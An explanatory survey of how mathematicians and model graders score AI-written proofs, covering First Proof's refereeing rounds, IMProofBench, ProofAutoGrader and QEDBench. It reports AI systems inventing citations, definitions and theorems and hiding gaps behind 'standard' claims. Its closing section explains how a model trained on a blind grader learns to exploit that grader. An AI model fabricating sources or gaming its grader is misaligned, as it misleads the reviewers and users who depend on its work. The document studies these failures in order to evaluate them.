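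When graders disagree about partial credit, there is no correct score for them to discover. If one grader thinks an incomplete argument is worth 2 points and another thinks it is worth 3, discussion may reveal something one of them missed, but the score may also be decided by whoever is more confident or less tired. Ma and colleagues resolved their graders' disagreements through discussion, so users of their data get one score for each proof. Another five experts using the same marking schemes might well have agreed on different scores for some of the incomplete proofs. The agreed partial scores mainly reflect a shared convention, which is still useful for comparing models if the graders apply it consistently.

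Adjudication also can't correct an error that both graders missed, because nobody disputes the verdict. Huang and colleagues found critical errors in proofs that human graders had given full marks, and a second grader doesn't necessarily catch such mistakes. Two people with similar training, the same marking scheme and the same model-written list of possible problems are especially likely to miss the same error. Also, only about a tenth of the Open Proof Corpus had a second grader, so if the 5% error rate is right, around 230 of the other 4,500 or so labels are wrong.

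Testing a consensus requires an independent judgment, such as scores from a new panel that doesn't know the agreed ones. Competition juries could help with this. MathArena submitted one set of model-written solutions to the 2025 Miklós Schweitzer contest, a Hungarian competition for university students, whose jury didn't know that a model had written them. It also submitted six sets to the 2025 Putnam, whose graders did know. Having a separate team score the same solutions would show whether two groups that each agree internally also agree with each other.

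Until such comparisons exist, averaging seems better than forced consensus when two graders' scores differ slightly, and discussion seems better when they differ widely. Petrov and colleagues averaged their two graders' scores, which turns a 2 and a 3 into 2.5 and keeps some of the uncertainty. But averaging a 7 and a 2 gives 4.5, which neither grader would defend, and the most likely explanation for the gap is that one of them missed something. Publishing the two original scores with the final one would let readers see which scores the graders had to negotiate.

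## How research mathematicians referee AI-written proofs

Competition graders have a marking scheme, and many people can explain the solutions to the problems they grade. Referees of research-level proofs rarely have either advantage, so one might expect them to disagree more.

### How often experts agree

In *IMProofBench*, Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025) measured agreement between research mathematicians on a small scale. Their benchmark has 77 problems, which range from hard oral-exam questions for graduate students to open research questions (23 of the 77). The mathematician who wrote a problem grades the models' answers to it without knowing which model wrote which. The grader gives each answer a progress score from 0 (no progress) to 3 (a complete solution) and records which of four kinds of error and four kinds of achievement it shows.

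For 43 of the questions, several people graded independently, which produced 144 pairs of judgments. The progress scores were identical in 56.2% of pairs and within one point in 89.6%. The 89.6% partly reflects the short scale, because two people picking from four scores at random would be within one point of each other 62.5% of the time. The rate of identical scores is close to the 58% that Ospanov and colleagues measured on olympiad proofs, where graders had eight scores to choose from. The two sets of proofs are too different for a strict comparison, but these results don't suggest that research mathematicians agree more easily than olympiad graders.

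| Achievement | Agreement | Error | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the right end result | 93.7% | Invents facts or sources | 74.4% |
| Understands the problem | 81.5% | Misunderstands a concept | 74.0% |
| Makes useful progress | 75.9% | Miscalculates | 70.4% |
| Shows insight | 68.9% | Uses faulty logic | 66.7% |

Graders nearly always agreed on whether the final result was right, but one pair in three disagreed about whether the logic was faulty. Agreement on some types of error may be no better than chance. If two graders each reported invented facts in 15% of answers at random, they would agree 74.5% of the time. Nobody has published how often graders reported each error in this sample, so the chance level could be lower. Still, the benchmark's statistics on error types, such as the logical errors that graders found in 40% of Claude Opus 4.6's answers, are much less certain than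 its counts of complete solutions.

Schmitt and colleagues found that some disagreements arose because the second grader didn't know that a theorem cited by the model existed and applied, and so marked a good solution wrong. They expect this to happen less with the official graders, who know the literature around their own problems. That is plausible, but it also means each official score depends on one person.

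### A first round without referees

First Proof, a project that poses unpublished research problems to AI systems, began with no formal grading. On 5 February 2026, its organizers published ten problems they had solved themselves and kept the solutions encrypted for about a week. Anyone could try the problems with any system, and mathematicians discussed the results on a public message board. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* that the organizers soon found some of the AI solutions nearly impossible to vet.

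Before releasing the problems, the organizers had also tried public models on them, and *First Proof Solutions and Comments* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) discusses the best responses. The models wrote confident proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct (Howlett, 2026, *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*). Howlett calls most of the outside submissions "a lot of very convincing nonsense".

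OpenAI initially misjudged one of its own proofs. When the company posted its attempts on 14 February, its chief scientist said six of the ten had a high chance of being correct, though mathematicians were already pointing to possible holes in at least one of them. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) lowered the number to five. The company had first believed its proof for problem 2 was likely correct, but changed its mind after reading the organizers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians.

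Google DeepMind organized its own expert review of its agent, Aletheia. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of the agent and asked at least two academic mathematicians, some partly affiliated with Google, about each problem it answered. The reviewers found a fatal error in one version's solution to problem 7, which applied a familiar rule about the Euler characteristic without establishing certain finiteness conditions that the rule needs. The Euler characteristic is a number that describes a shape. For a polyhedron, it is the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces, so a cube has 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Under the rule, if a symmetry swaps the points of a shape in pairs and leaves none in place, gluing each pair together should halve the number. For example, gluing the opposite points of a cube's surface leaves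 4 corners, 6 edges and 3 faces, and 4 − 6 + 3 = 1.

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes this error as highly concealed. By convention, specialists also assume that the groups in question are "linear", which is not true of such groups in general. An outsider who didn't know this convention could object to the harmless assumption and still miss the real error.

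Five of Google's seven reviewers called Aletheia's better solution to Problem 8 correct, and the other two called it incomplete. Nobody found an error, but most thought that two of its steps were vague. Feng and colleagues concluded that the reviewers disagreed about how much a proof may leave out and still be "publishable after minor revisions". They counted the problem as solved because a majority had accepted the proof, which brought Aletheia's score to six out of ten. *RMA* (2026), which evaluates other first-round solutions, counts a solution as correct only if at least three experts review it and all of them accept it, and calls split cases inconclusive. Under that rule, Aletheia would have solved five.

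Because the round had no official verdicts, totals vary by source. Moskowitz reports that all the systems together solved at least six problems. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* credits Google and OpenAI with solving eight "at least partially", the same total as the two companies' own lists combined.

### Thirty referees and four verdicts

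For the second round, in June 2026, First Proof ran the AI systems itself and appointed referees. It tested four systems, labeled A to D. System C was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, given one prompt per problem. The others were harnesses, programs that call public models many times and have them check each other's work. System A, ProofCouncil, came from a team that included several people behind *IMProofBench*. System B came from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and system D, Momus, from Princeton. Technical errors on OpenAI's side left ProofCouncil without an answer to problem 6, so the referees had 39 solutions to judge.

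The mathematicians who contributed the problems suggested referees, and First Proof recruited three for each problem. The referees met at Harvard for two days, and each anonymized solution went to two or three of them, depending on how intricate it seemed. They could ask each other to clarify mathematical points but had to reach their own judgments. An editorial board then read the reports and issued one verdict per solution.

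| Verdict | Meaning | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Only matters of style remain | 5 |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that someone can readily correct | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw in carrying out the strategy, needing significant work | 3 |
| Reject | The strategy is not clearly salvageable | 19 |

Some referees asked where one category ended and the next began. To separate minor from major revisions when a solution had a mathematical error or gap, Abouzaid and colleagues told them to call the revision minor if they would trust a mathematician with the relevant knowledge to fix the problem so completely that nobody would need to check the correction.

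This is a better question than "is the gap small?" because it focuses the referee on the repair. A long omitted calculation could pass if it is standard, while a single missing sentence could fail if nobody is sure what it should say. The question is also more precise than the phrase that divided Google's reviewers, though two experts could still answer it differently because the answer depends on how much they trust an imagined colleague.

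The organizers also told referees not to rate a comprehensible and correct solution below "minor revisions", even if its writing or citations were poor. Referees agreed that the UCLA system's solution to problem 7 did not meet publication standards, but it was rated "minor revisions" because its arguments were correct. ProofCouncil's solution to problem 2 received the same rating, although it adapted a published paper by Richard Schwartz, partly line by line, without citing it. Abouzaid and colleagues say that a journal would probably have rejected that solution immediately.

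First Proof counted the top two verdicts as passes. By that standard ProofCouncil solved six problems, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and the UCLA system five each, and Momus one. ProofCouncil and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro each produced two flawless solutions, the UCLA system one, and Momus none. At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems, but *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against reading this as a 70% score, because no single system solved all seven. Nine of that survey's authors had developed or supervised the UCLA system, and they disclose this conflict of interest.

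ProofCouncil's score is also ambiguous because its answer to problem 6 is missing. *ProofCouncil* (2026) leaves that problem out and reports six of nine. Abouzaid and colleagues think it plausible that ProofCouncil would have solved it, since its main underlying model, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, did so flawlessly.

### Split and borderline verdicts

The editors mention few open disagreements between referees in their summaries. In one, over ProofCouncil's solution to problem 1 (submission 1A), one referee recommended minor revisions because some statements were hard to understand, and the other considered the solution essentially flawless. The second referee had noticed a description of the proof's strategy that was "at best misleading" and possibly false, but disregarded it because the proof never used it. The editors chose minor revisions.

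Submission 8A, also by ProofCouncil, was harder to classify. Its argument depended on a fact that it wrongly attributed to the literature, though the referees thought the fact was probably true. They spent a lot of time on it and found some ideas for a proof, but agreed that proving it would take substantial work. They debated whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions, and the editors rejected it.

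ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to problem 10 (submission 10C) had a similar fault. It cited a paper for the main technical result it needed but gave no hint of how to apply that result. All three referees recommended major revisions, partly because the rest of the strategy was coherent, though one placed the solution between major revisions and rejection.

The difference between these two verdicts is defensible, because the referees of 10C knew that the approach could work, while those of 8A only suspected that the missing fact was true. But verdicts then depend on what referees know about an approach the system didn't complete. A different panel, or the same one with more time, might have found a proof for 8A and upgraded it.

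None of these three disputes affected a system's score, because none was over whether a proof needed minor or major revisions. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* still gives ranges for two systems, "six or seven" for ProofCouncil and "four to five" for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and attributes them to the "somewhat murky threshold" for minor revisions.

The few reported splits between referees aren't comparable with the agreement rates in *IMProofBench*, because the referees worked in the same building and could talk, and on 8A they evidently discussed the verdict itself. The process also had no second panel or planted errors, so it can't show how many faults the referees missed. But the same small group judged every system's solution to a problem, which makes comparisons between systems fairer, since an unusually strict group would lower all four scores on its problem.

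### Separate scores and negative marks

In June, a flawless argument with missing citations and an argument with a small mathematical error could both receive "minor revisions". In the third round, in October 2026, First Proof scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately to prevent this. That round's problems had human proofs of up to 12 pages, compared with eight in June and five in February.

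Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct at 0.5 or above, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). An unanswered problem scored zero. Wrong proofs had carried no penalty in June, and First Proof introduced the negative scores to encourage systems to submit nothing when they had no good answer. If a correct proof earns 1 and a wrong one −1, submitting raises the expected score only when the proof is more likely right than wrong.

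| System | Submitted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 10 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 10 | 7 |
| MerLean (academic team) | 10 | 4 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | 5 | 3 |
| Humanize (built on the open-weight model Kimi K3) | 10 | 0 |

Siege was the only system to withhold answers, which saved it from possible penalties. Of the answers it submitted, 60% were correct, compared with 70% for GPT-6 Astra, which answered everything. Siege submitted only five answers, so the difference could easily be luck. The headline counts also leave out the penalties, since solutions that score −1 and 0 are both counted as "not solved".

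Every problem had at least one correct solution. The separate scores showed that correctness had improved faster than the writing. Referees considered the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and in seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions received negative average scores for exposition.

According to First Proof's announcement, ProofCouncil solved two more problems than in the previous round, which would make seven, but the published June verdicts show six. The announcement presumably counts an answer to problem 6 that ProofCouncil never produced.

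Averaging can hide disagreement that the June summaries would have described. If two referees score a solution 1 and 0, the average is 0.5 and the solution counts as correct, although one referee gave it no credit. Scores of 1, 1 and −0.5 also average 0.5. The announcement includes no agreement rate, but First Proof published the referee reports, so others can check how often averaging hid disagreement.

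### Where the errors were

In the June reports, which describe the faults in most detail, referees repeatedly found that systems worked out the routine parts of an argument with great care and passed quickly over the hardest step. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to problem 8 is readable and covers easy material at length, but its treatment of the crucial point is one vague paragraph that appeals to standard arguments and cites important books and papers unrelated to the claim. The UCLA system's solution to problem 9 was correct, but it includes an explanation of a step as simple as (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1.

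Before the test, Payne and Wang, who contributed problem 8, gave a sufficiently advanced system a 60–70% chance of guessing the right answer and constructing the required map, but only a 40–50% chance of clearly verifying that the map worked. No system passed that problem.

The solutions often gave a faulty citation where they should have proved the hard step. Referees flagged citations that were wrong, irrelevant or invented in at least 12 of the 39 solutions. The clearest case is submission 4C, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to the fourth problem, a question about maps between four-dimensional boxes contributed by Larry Guth. The model quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, attributed it to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Guth, and deduced the answer from it. All three referees noticed that the paper contains no such statement.

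The error in submission 5C, by the same model, was much subtler. The problem was to determine whether a process in which a curve changes randomly over time can have more than one invariant measure, meaning a probability distribution over curves that the process leaves unchanged. The model correctly proved that one exists, which is fairly easy. To prove that there is only one, it needed a property to hold for every starting curve, and cited a theorem for this. The actual theorem gives the property only for almost every starting curve, which allows exceptions that have probability zero under the known distribution.

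The difficulty lies in those exceptions, because a second invariant measure could be concentrated entirely on them. The solution even described the property as the "key point". It used a real theorem on the right topic but replaced "almost every" with "every". Abouzaid and colleagues say that a non-expert would have trouble isolating the error.

On problem 3, the UCLA system and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro both used nearly the same two lemmas and attributed them to published sources that don't contain them. The referees found a counterexample to one of the UCLA system's lemmas. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's version of that lemma, slightly weakened, would have proved a form of a conjecture that was still open. The UCLA system was built on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, so the similarity of the two solutions was not independent confirmation, though someone comparing them might have taken it that way. Schmitt and colleagues had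 already warned that even different models sometimes take the same shortcut, creating a false sense of consensus.

In problem 10, Momus made up a definition of the central concept and cited a paper that predates any definition of that concept in the required generality. The rest of its argument was therefore about a different concept.

Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, reports that systems invented facts even when explicitly told to check their references. Johannes Schmitt of the ProofCouncil team told Castelvecchi that on some of the problems the systems failed to solve, they were missing one more unexpected idea, which the human proof used to close the last gap. A system that lacks only that idea can write many sound pages and still leave a gap in the proof.

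Missing citations don't make a proof wrong, but they make it slower to check. ProofCouncil's solution to problem 9 lists the right papers in its bibliography but doesn't cite them in the text, where it calls some recent results "standard". Referees said this made the solution harder to check.

### Why such proofs are hard to check

In human-written papers, authors tend to write most about the hard steps, so referees who lack time to check everything take a short passage as a sign that the step is routine. These AI-written proofs often gave detail on routine steps and left out hard ones. A referee who sampled a few detailed passages would have found them correct and become more confident in the part that was missing.

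Schmitt and colleagues found that models tend to be "economical with their mistakes", adding one false claim or convenient assumption that makes the problem much easier, often presented as a "well-known result". A weak human proof is more likely to have trouble in several places, any of which would alert the reader. This comparison comes from experience, not from an experiment in which referees read bad proofs of both kinds.

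Checking citations also takes more work. Referees can usually assume that a theorem cited by a colleague exists and is roughly as described. For these AI-written proofs, they had to find the source, locate the statement and compare its conditions with the ones the argument needed. In submission 8A, one cited source contained a relevant theorem but proved only a special case. Referees can also be too suspicious. The *IMProofBench* graders failed good solutions because they doubted theorems that turned out to be real.

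In ordinary refereeing, the author can answer questions. Feng and colleagues thought a system might still count as working alone if it clarified a technical point for a reviewer. But they noted that it takes an expert to find the weak points worth asking about, and they chose not to interact with their model at all. In First Proof's first round, OpenAI asked its model to expand some proofs after experts had commented. Later rounds allowed one attempt and no further exchange. This keeps human help out of the test, but it also removes the easiest way to find out whether a gap in a proof hides an error.

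Correct proofs could also be slow to check. One referee called the UCLA system's solution to problem 6 essentially flawless on a technical level, but found its unmotivated, interleaved arguments "quite difficult to check line-by-line". ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to problem 7 did not specify which method it used to compute homology, a standard way of detecting holes in a shape. None of the solutions to problem 2, which is about folding strips into Möbius bands, included a figure. Moskowitz reports that some correct proofs took a mathematician hours to decipher, and quotes Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organizers, on "how hard it is to check these solutions".

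Some bad proofs were easy to reject. Momus's solution to problem 4 contains two false inequalities on its first page. One referee showed they were false by enlarging both boxes by a factor c, which multiplies one side by c⁴ and the other by c⁵. Several other solutions were explicitly partial. Momus's solutions to problems 1 and 8 were attempted proofs of false statements. The referees rejected both knowing the right answer, which they wouldn't know when refereeing a proof of an open problem.

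### Correct proofs that surprised the referees

The strongest solution in June was ProofCouncil's answer to problem 5, on which ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had misquoted a theorem. The mathematicians who contributed the problem had needed four to five weeks and a team with complementary expertise to solve it. ProofCouncil used a known tool, the stochastic sewing lemma, in a different way and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result than they had. All three referees rated the solution essentially flawless but wanted better exposition.

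Problem 7 is whether a certain kind of space can always be shrunk to a point. It cannot, and all four systems found counterexamples. ProofCouncil also showed that its example is topologically a sphere, which the question did not require, and one referee thought most topologists would choose this approach. On problem 9, three systems found correct descriptions of the same set of numbers, each different from the others and from the human one. The referees thought ProofCouncil's description was simpler than the human one but less natural.

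These solutions are good evidence that the systems weren't just reproducing proofs from the literature. They were also harder to referee, because referees could not check them against the human proof. By contrast, the three correct solutions to problem 2 followed the outline of Schwartz's published paper.

Problem 3 shows how much judgment a passing grade can involve. It concerns independent random variables that each equal 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The task is to find the values of p for which every weighted average of these variables is at least p with probability at least p. Milojević and Sudakov, who contributed the problem, had proved that this holds whenever p is at most 10⁻⁴⁶. They suspected that it might hold up to 1/3, but thought a proof could be as hard as a conjecture that had been open for almost 40 years.

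ProofCouncil showed that the inequality can fail for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. It proved that the inequality holds when p is 1/k for a whole number k, and when p is 2/k for k of at least 6, a result that appears to be new. But it missed the link to the old conjecture, which would have let it cover the contributors' range of very small p. Each answer contains results that the other lacks. All three referees recommended minor revisions, so the problem was counted among the seven solved in June, although nobody has fully answered it.

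## Testing model graders against human grades

While preparing for the 2025 IMO, Google had experts grade proofs by 170 internal systems on 30 problems, or about 5,000 proofs if every system attempted every problem. Few teams can pay for that much expert grading, so model graders do much of the work. Researchers test a model grader by running it on proofs that people have already graded, without showing it the human grades, and comparing the two sets of scores.

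### How a model grader works

A model grader is usually an ordinary language model with a long prompt. ProofAutoGrader, which Luong and colleagues built for IMO-ProofBench, runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro and receives the problem, the candidate proof, a reference solution and grading guidelines for that problem. The prompt instructs the model to study the reference solution, verify every step of the candidate proof, assess how much real progress the proof makes and award 7, 6, 1 or 0 points. It also warns about solutions that "pretend" to be correct.

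Grading mathematical steps and proofs is much harder for a model than checking final answers. A separate grader built on the same model, which only had to decide whether two short answers were equivalent, matched the human verdict on 791 of 800 solutions.

### Matching averages and mismatched grades

Luong and colleagues ran ProofAutoGrader on proofs by 14 public models and compared each model's average grade with its average human grade. The correlation was 0.96 on the 30 basic problems and 0.93 on the 30 advanced ones, where 1 would mean that the averages lie exactly on a rising straight line. Ranking the 14 models by the grader's averages would therefore give nearly the same result as ranking them by the experts' averages.

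The models' human scores on the basic problems ranged from about 12% to more than 80%, and a spread that wide makes a high correlation easier to get. The correlation was lower, 0.87, on the 170 internal systems, perhaps because those systems were closer in quality.

A high correlation between averages says little about single grades. In this invented example, a human and a model grader each score four proofs by three systems:

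| System | Grader | Proof 1 | Proof 2 | Proof 3 | Proof 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Human | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 1.75 |
| X | Model | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 1.75 |
| Y | Human | 7 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Y | Model | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Z | Human | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 5.25 |
| Z | Model | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 5.25 |

The averages are identical, so their correlation is 1, but the two graders agree on only 4 of the 12 proofs. Correlation is also unaffected by a constant shift, so it would still be 1 if the model added a point to every average.

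ProofAutoGrader is far better than this. When Luong and colleagues compared its grades with the human grades for all 840 proofs, the most common confusion was between "Incorrect" and "Partial", which are only a point apart. But it tended to score too high, and some of its mistakes were serious. In one problem, twice the sum of four positive numbers is at least their product. A solution correctly stated that the sum is at least 4 times the fourth root of the product, then concluded that 8 times the fourth root is at least the product. That doesn't follow, because 8 times the fourth root can be less than twice the sum. For 10, 2, 1 and 1, twice the sum is 28 and the product is 20, but 8 times the fourth root of 20 is only about 16.9. The human grader gave the solution 0 points, while ProofAutoGrader accepted the step.

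ProofAutoGrader can also be too harsh. One geometry proof with an original method relied on a lemma that left out a necessary condition. With the condition added, the lemma is easy to prove and the proof is complete, so the human grader gave it 6. ProofAutoGrader correctly identified the lemma as false as written and gave the proof 0. Luong and colleagues recommend using ProofAutoGrader alongside human checking whenever the result for an individual proof matters, and they based their main results on human grades.

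Their IMO-GradingBench tests how well models grade individual proofs. Its 1,000 proofs are split roughly equally among four categories, from correct to incorrect, and the model sees only the problem and the proof. The five models tested chose the right category for 44% to 54% of the proofs, compared with about 25% for random guessing. Part of the drop comes from the lack of a reference solution, and the rest comes from scoring proofs one at a time, so that errors no longer cancel.

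### Partial credit

Mahdavi and colleagues found that most of the difficulty in grading comes from incomplete proofs. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade proofs from 0 to 7 in a single call, without a reference solution. On the MathArena solutions, its scores had a correlation of 0.67 with the human scores but differed from them by 2.3 points on average. Giving every proof the average human score would have reduced that difference to 1.9 points.

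The model separated complete proofs from incomplete ones well. But it almost never gave a score below 3, so proofs that people considered worthless got nearly half marks. A pass-or-fail test would not have revealed this problem.

To help the grader, the researchers then collected correct solutions from a mathematics forum and had it find the ones most similar to the proof it was grading. In the fuller versions, the grader also broke a similar solution into steps and wrote a marking scheme before scoring. The table shows the average error in points and the weighted kappa on both datasets.

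| Help given to the grader | MathArena: error | MathArena: kappa | IMO shortlist: error | IMO shortlist: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.32 | 0.36 | 1.76 | 0.43 |
| Similar solution | 2.27 | 0.42 | 1.58 | 0.55 |
| Similar solution and marking scheme | 1.49 | 0.67 | 1.26 | 0.70 |
| Same, with points for milestones reached | 1.26 | 0.73 | 1.20 | 0.71 |

On the MathArena proofs, giving the grader a correct solution alone barely helped, and most of the improvement came with the marking scheme. This makes sense if the grader's main weakness was in predicting how many points people give for a partial result. Averaging scores from several runs did not consistently improve most versions of the grader, which suggests that its errors came from systematic bias rather than random noise.

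### University proofs under two standards

Olympiad problems have a strong convention about what a proof must contain, while university mathematics has several conventions. For *QEDBench*, 48 experts with doctoral-level training spent more than 1,000 hours grading model-written proofs of 272 problems from advanced undergraduate and early graduate courses. Seven model graders then scored the same proofs under two standards. The expert standard allows well-known graduate theorems and lets a proof skip steps that a specialist would find trivial. The course standard penalizes proofs that use advanced theorems without deriving them.

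Under the expert standard, which the human graders also used, people passed 67.7% of the proofs. DeepSeek-V3 had the closest pass rate, 72.2%, but it disagreed with people on about 21% of all proofs. It passed 39.6% of the proofs that people had failed and failed 12.3% of those that people had passed, and these two kinds of error largely cancel in the pass rate. GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest grader overall, passed 38% of the proofs that people had failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 75% of them.

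The model graders' bias depended on the area of mathematics. In combinatorics, some scored proofs as much as 0.36 higher than people did, on a scale from 0 to 1. In complex analysis, some scored them about 0.15 lower, apparently because they penalized proofs for leaving out standard steps, which the experts allowed.

Changing the standard made little difference. GPT-5.2 Pro's scores had a correlation of 0.69 with the human scores under the expert standard and 0.67 under the course standard. *QEDBench* concludes that prompts do little to change how a model grades. The evidence for this is incomplete. GPT-5.2 Pro's scores barely moved, but no person graded the proofs under the course standard, so we can't tell how far they should have moved.

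Some model graders made surprisingly basic mistakes. One solution by Claude Sonnet 4.5 contained only a restatement of the theorem and a plan to prove both directions separately, and it broke off in the middle of a word. People gave such fragments 0, but five model graders gave this one between 0.5 and 0.75. The test conditions probably made such mistakes more likely, because the graders had to reply with only a score and wrote their reasons in answer to a second prompt. A model that doesn't reason privately before replying therefore couldn't work through the proof before scoring it.

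### Cheap and expensive graders

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) compared three cheap open-weight models with two models that were at the frontier in spring 2026. Each model scored 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench and was given a reference solution but no marking scheme for the problem. A score of 6 points or more counted as a pass.

| Grader | Same verdict as human | Kappa | Price for 200 proofs |
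|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B (cheap) | 87.5% | 0.72 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (cheap) | 86.0% | 0.66 | $0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (frontier) | 85.5% | 0.68 | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (frontier) | 84.0% | 0.66 | $7.07 |
| Gemma-4-31B (cheap) | 79.5% | 0.57 | $0.71 |
| Failing every proof | 71.5% | 0 | – |

Two of the cheap models did about as well as the frontier ones, but the order within the table is not reliable. GPT-OSS-120B's 87.5% was the best of its four runs, which averaged 85.1%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did better than GPT-OSS-120B on the full set of 1,000 proofs, and Gemma-4-31B, the last of the three cheap models in the table, was the best of them on the proofs from ProofBench. The general result also held on ProofBench, where the three cheap models had kappas between 0.61 and 0.73.

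The reference solution probably makes cheap grading possible, because the grader doesn't have to work out a correct argument itself. Grayzel cites another study in which cheap graders without a reference were about ten percentage points less accurate than frontier ones. The frontier models also came closer to the human ranking of the 200 proofs, so they may still be worth the price when partial credit matters.

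Combining the three cheap graders changed the kind of mistakes they made more than the number. When at least two of the three had to accept a proof, the panel accepted 91% of the proofs that people had passed, but people had failed 26% of the proofs it accepted. Requiring all three to accept lowered the first figure to 78% and the second to about 15%. The stricter rule seems right for training data, where a bad proof labeled as good does the most harm.

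### The ceiling set by human disagreement

All these tests treat the human grade as correct. But two graders of the Open Proof Corpus gave the same verdict on only about 90% of proofs, so a model that disagrees with one of them may be right.

Dekoninck and colleagues estimated each grader's error rate at about 5% by assuming that graders make independent mistakes. The same reasoning works for a human with error rate p and a model grader with error rate q:

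agreement = (1 − p)(1 − q) + pq

With p at 5%, a model's agreement with one person depends on its own error rate like this:

| Model's error rate | Agreement with one human grader |
|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% |
| 2% | 93.2% |
| 5% | 90.5% |
| 10% | 86.0% |

If the person is wrong on 5% of proofs, a perfect grader would agree with them on 95%, so no test against that person's verdicts alone could show that it was perfect. A grader that errs as often as the person would score 4.5 points lower, which is close to the margin of error of about 4 points on 200 proofs. Agreement above 95% would be a bad sign, because a model can only reach it by making some of the same mistakes as the person.

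The highest possible agreement with human graders is lower for partial credit, and there is no true score to compare grades against. If 60% of experts would give an incomplete proof 5 points and 40% would give it 6, two experts chosen at random would agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A model that always gave 5 would agree with a random expert 60% of the time, more often than the experts agree with each other, even if it understood the proof no better than they do.

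The ceiling is best measured on the same proofs that the models grade. Ospanov and colleagues did this with their 48 USAMO solutions, on which the two experts agreed with a weighted kappa of 0.76. The models in their main comparison stayed below 0.70 even with a reference solution and marking scheme, and reached at most 0.53 without them. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) reports a similar gap on solutions written by people. A second evaluator using the same marking scheme gave the same score as the first on 82% of them, and the model graders did worse. Among the failures that the paper classifies, the most common cause (41%) was misjudging how serious an error was. The models often gave credit for work that followed from a miscalculation when the marking scheme allowed none.

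Human disagreement therefore doesn't explain all of the models' errors on partial credit. It is less clear whether it explains their errors on pass-or-fail verdicts. The cheap graders agreed with the human grades about 87% of the time on IMO-GradingBench, which is close to the 90% agreement between people on the Open Proof Corpus. But the two datasets have different proofs and pass marks, and IMO-GradingBench gives only one grade for each proof.

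### When the model is right and the label is wrong

The clearest mathematical cases of wrong human grades are the critical errors that Huang and colleagues' models found in IMO-GradingBench proofs with full marks from human graders. Grayzel looked for similar cases without using people. The strict panel of three cheap graders had disagreed with the human verdict on 121 of the 1,000 proofs. GPT-5.5 regraded 40 of these without seeing any earlier score, and agreed with the human on 22 and with the panel on 18. This isn't strong evidence for either side, because GPT-5.5 is also a model grader and makes errors. Its written reasons often depended on a single judgment call, such as whether an olympiad proof may cite a classical theorem without proving it, and on such questions there may be no wrong label to correct.

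The scoring scale caused many of the other disputes. Of the 45 proofs that the panel passed and people failed, 32 had a human score of 4 or 5. The model graders could only give 0, 1, 6 or 7, so the closest scores they could give such a proof were 1 and 6.

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished physics research calculations from specialists and compared AI agents' final answers with the specialists' solutions. They first marked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrong on several problems that it had solved. When they consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and each corrected solution agreed with the model's answer. The model's final score was 49 out of 50. The specialists had made these errors on problems they chose themselves, in their own field, with as much time as they wanted.

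*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports a larger review, in which experts regraded answers to existing benchmarks. Of 98 errors on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, they attributed 86 to the benchmark, 4 to the automatic grader and 8 to the model. Of 74 errors on another benchmark, PRISM-Physics, they attributed 26 to the benchmark, 48 to the grader and none to the model.

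Reviews of this kind favor the model because people mainly recheck answers that the key marks wrong, which can only raise the model's score. If the model and the key make the same mistake, nobody rechecks the question. A fair audit would also recheck a random sample of the answers marked right. Even so, selective rechecking can't explain errors that experts confirmed in their own solutions.

Physics answers are also easier to settle than proofs, because two specialists can redo a calculation and compare numbers. Specialists judging a proof can agree on the mathematics and still disagree on whether a gap matters.

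### Shared blind spots

If a developer trains a proof-writing model with rewards from a model grader that misses a certain kind of false step, the model learns to write more of those steps. If the developer then measures progress with a related grader, the score rises and the false steps remain. A low grader error rate on ordinary proofs does not prevent this, because training pushes the model towards whatever errors the grader misses.

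There is good evidence that models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. The rate was substantially higher for accurate models, and for models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used a measure that removes the agreement expected from accuracy alone, and also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models improved. Neither result is about proofs, and some wrong options are more plausible than others, which may explain some of the agreement. But both suggest that replacing a grader with a better one from another company may not remove the problem of shared mistakes.

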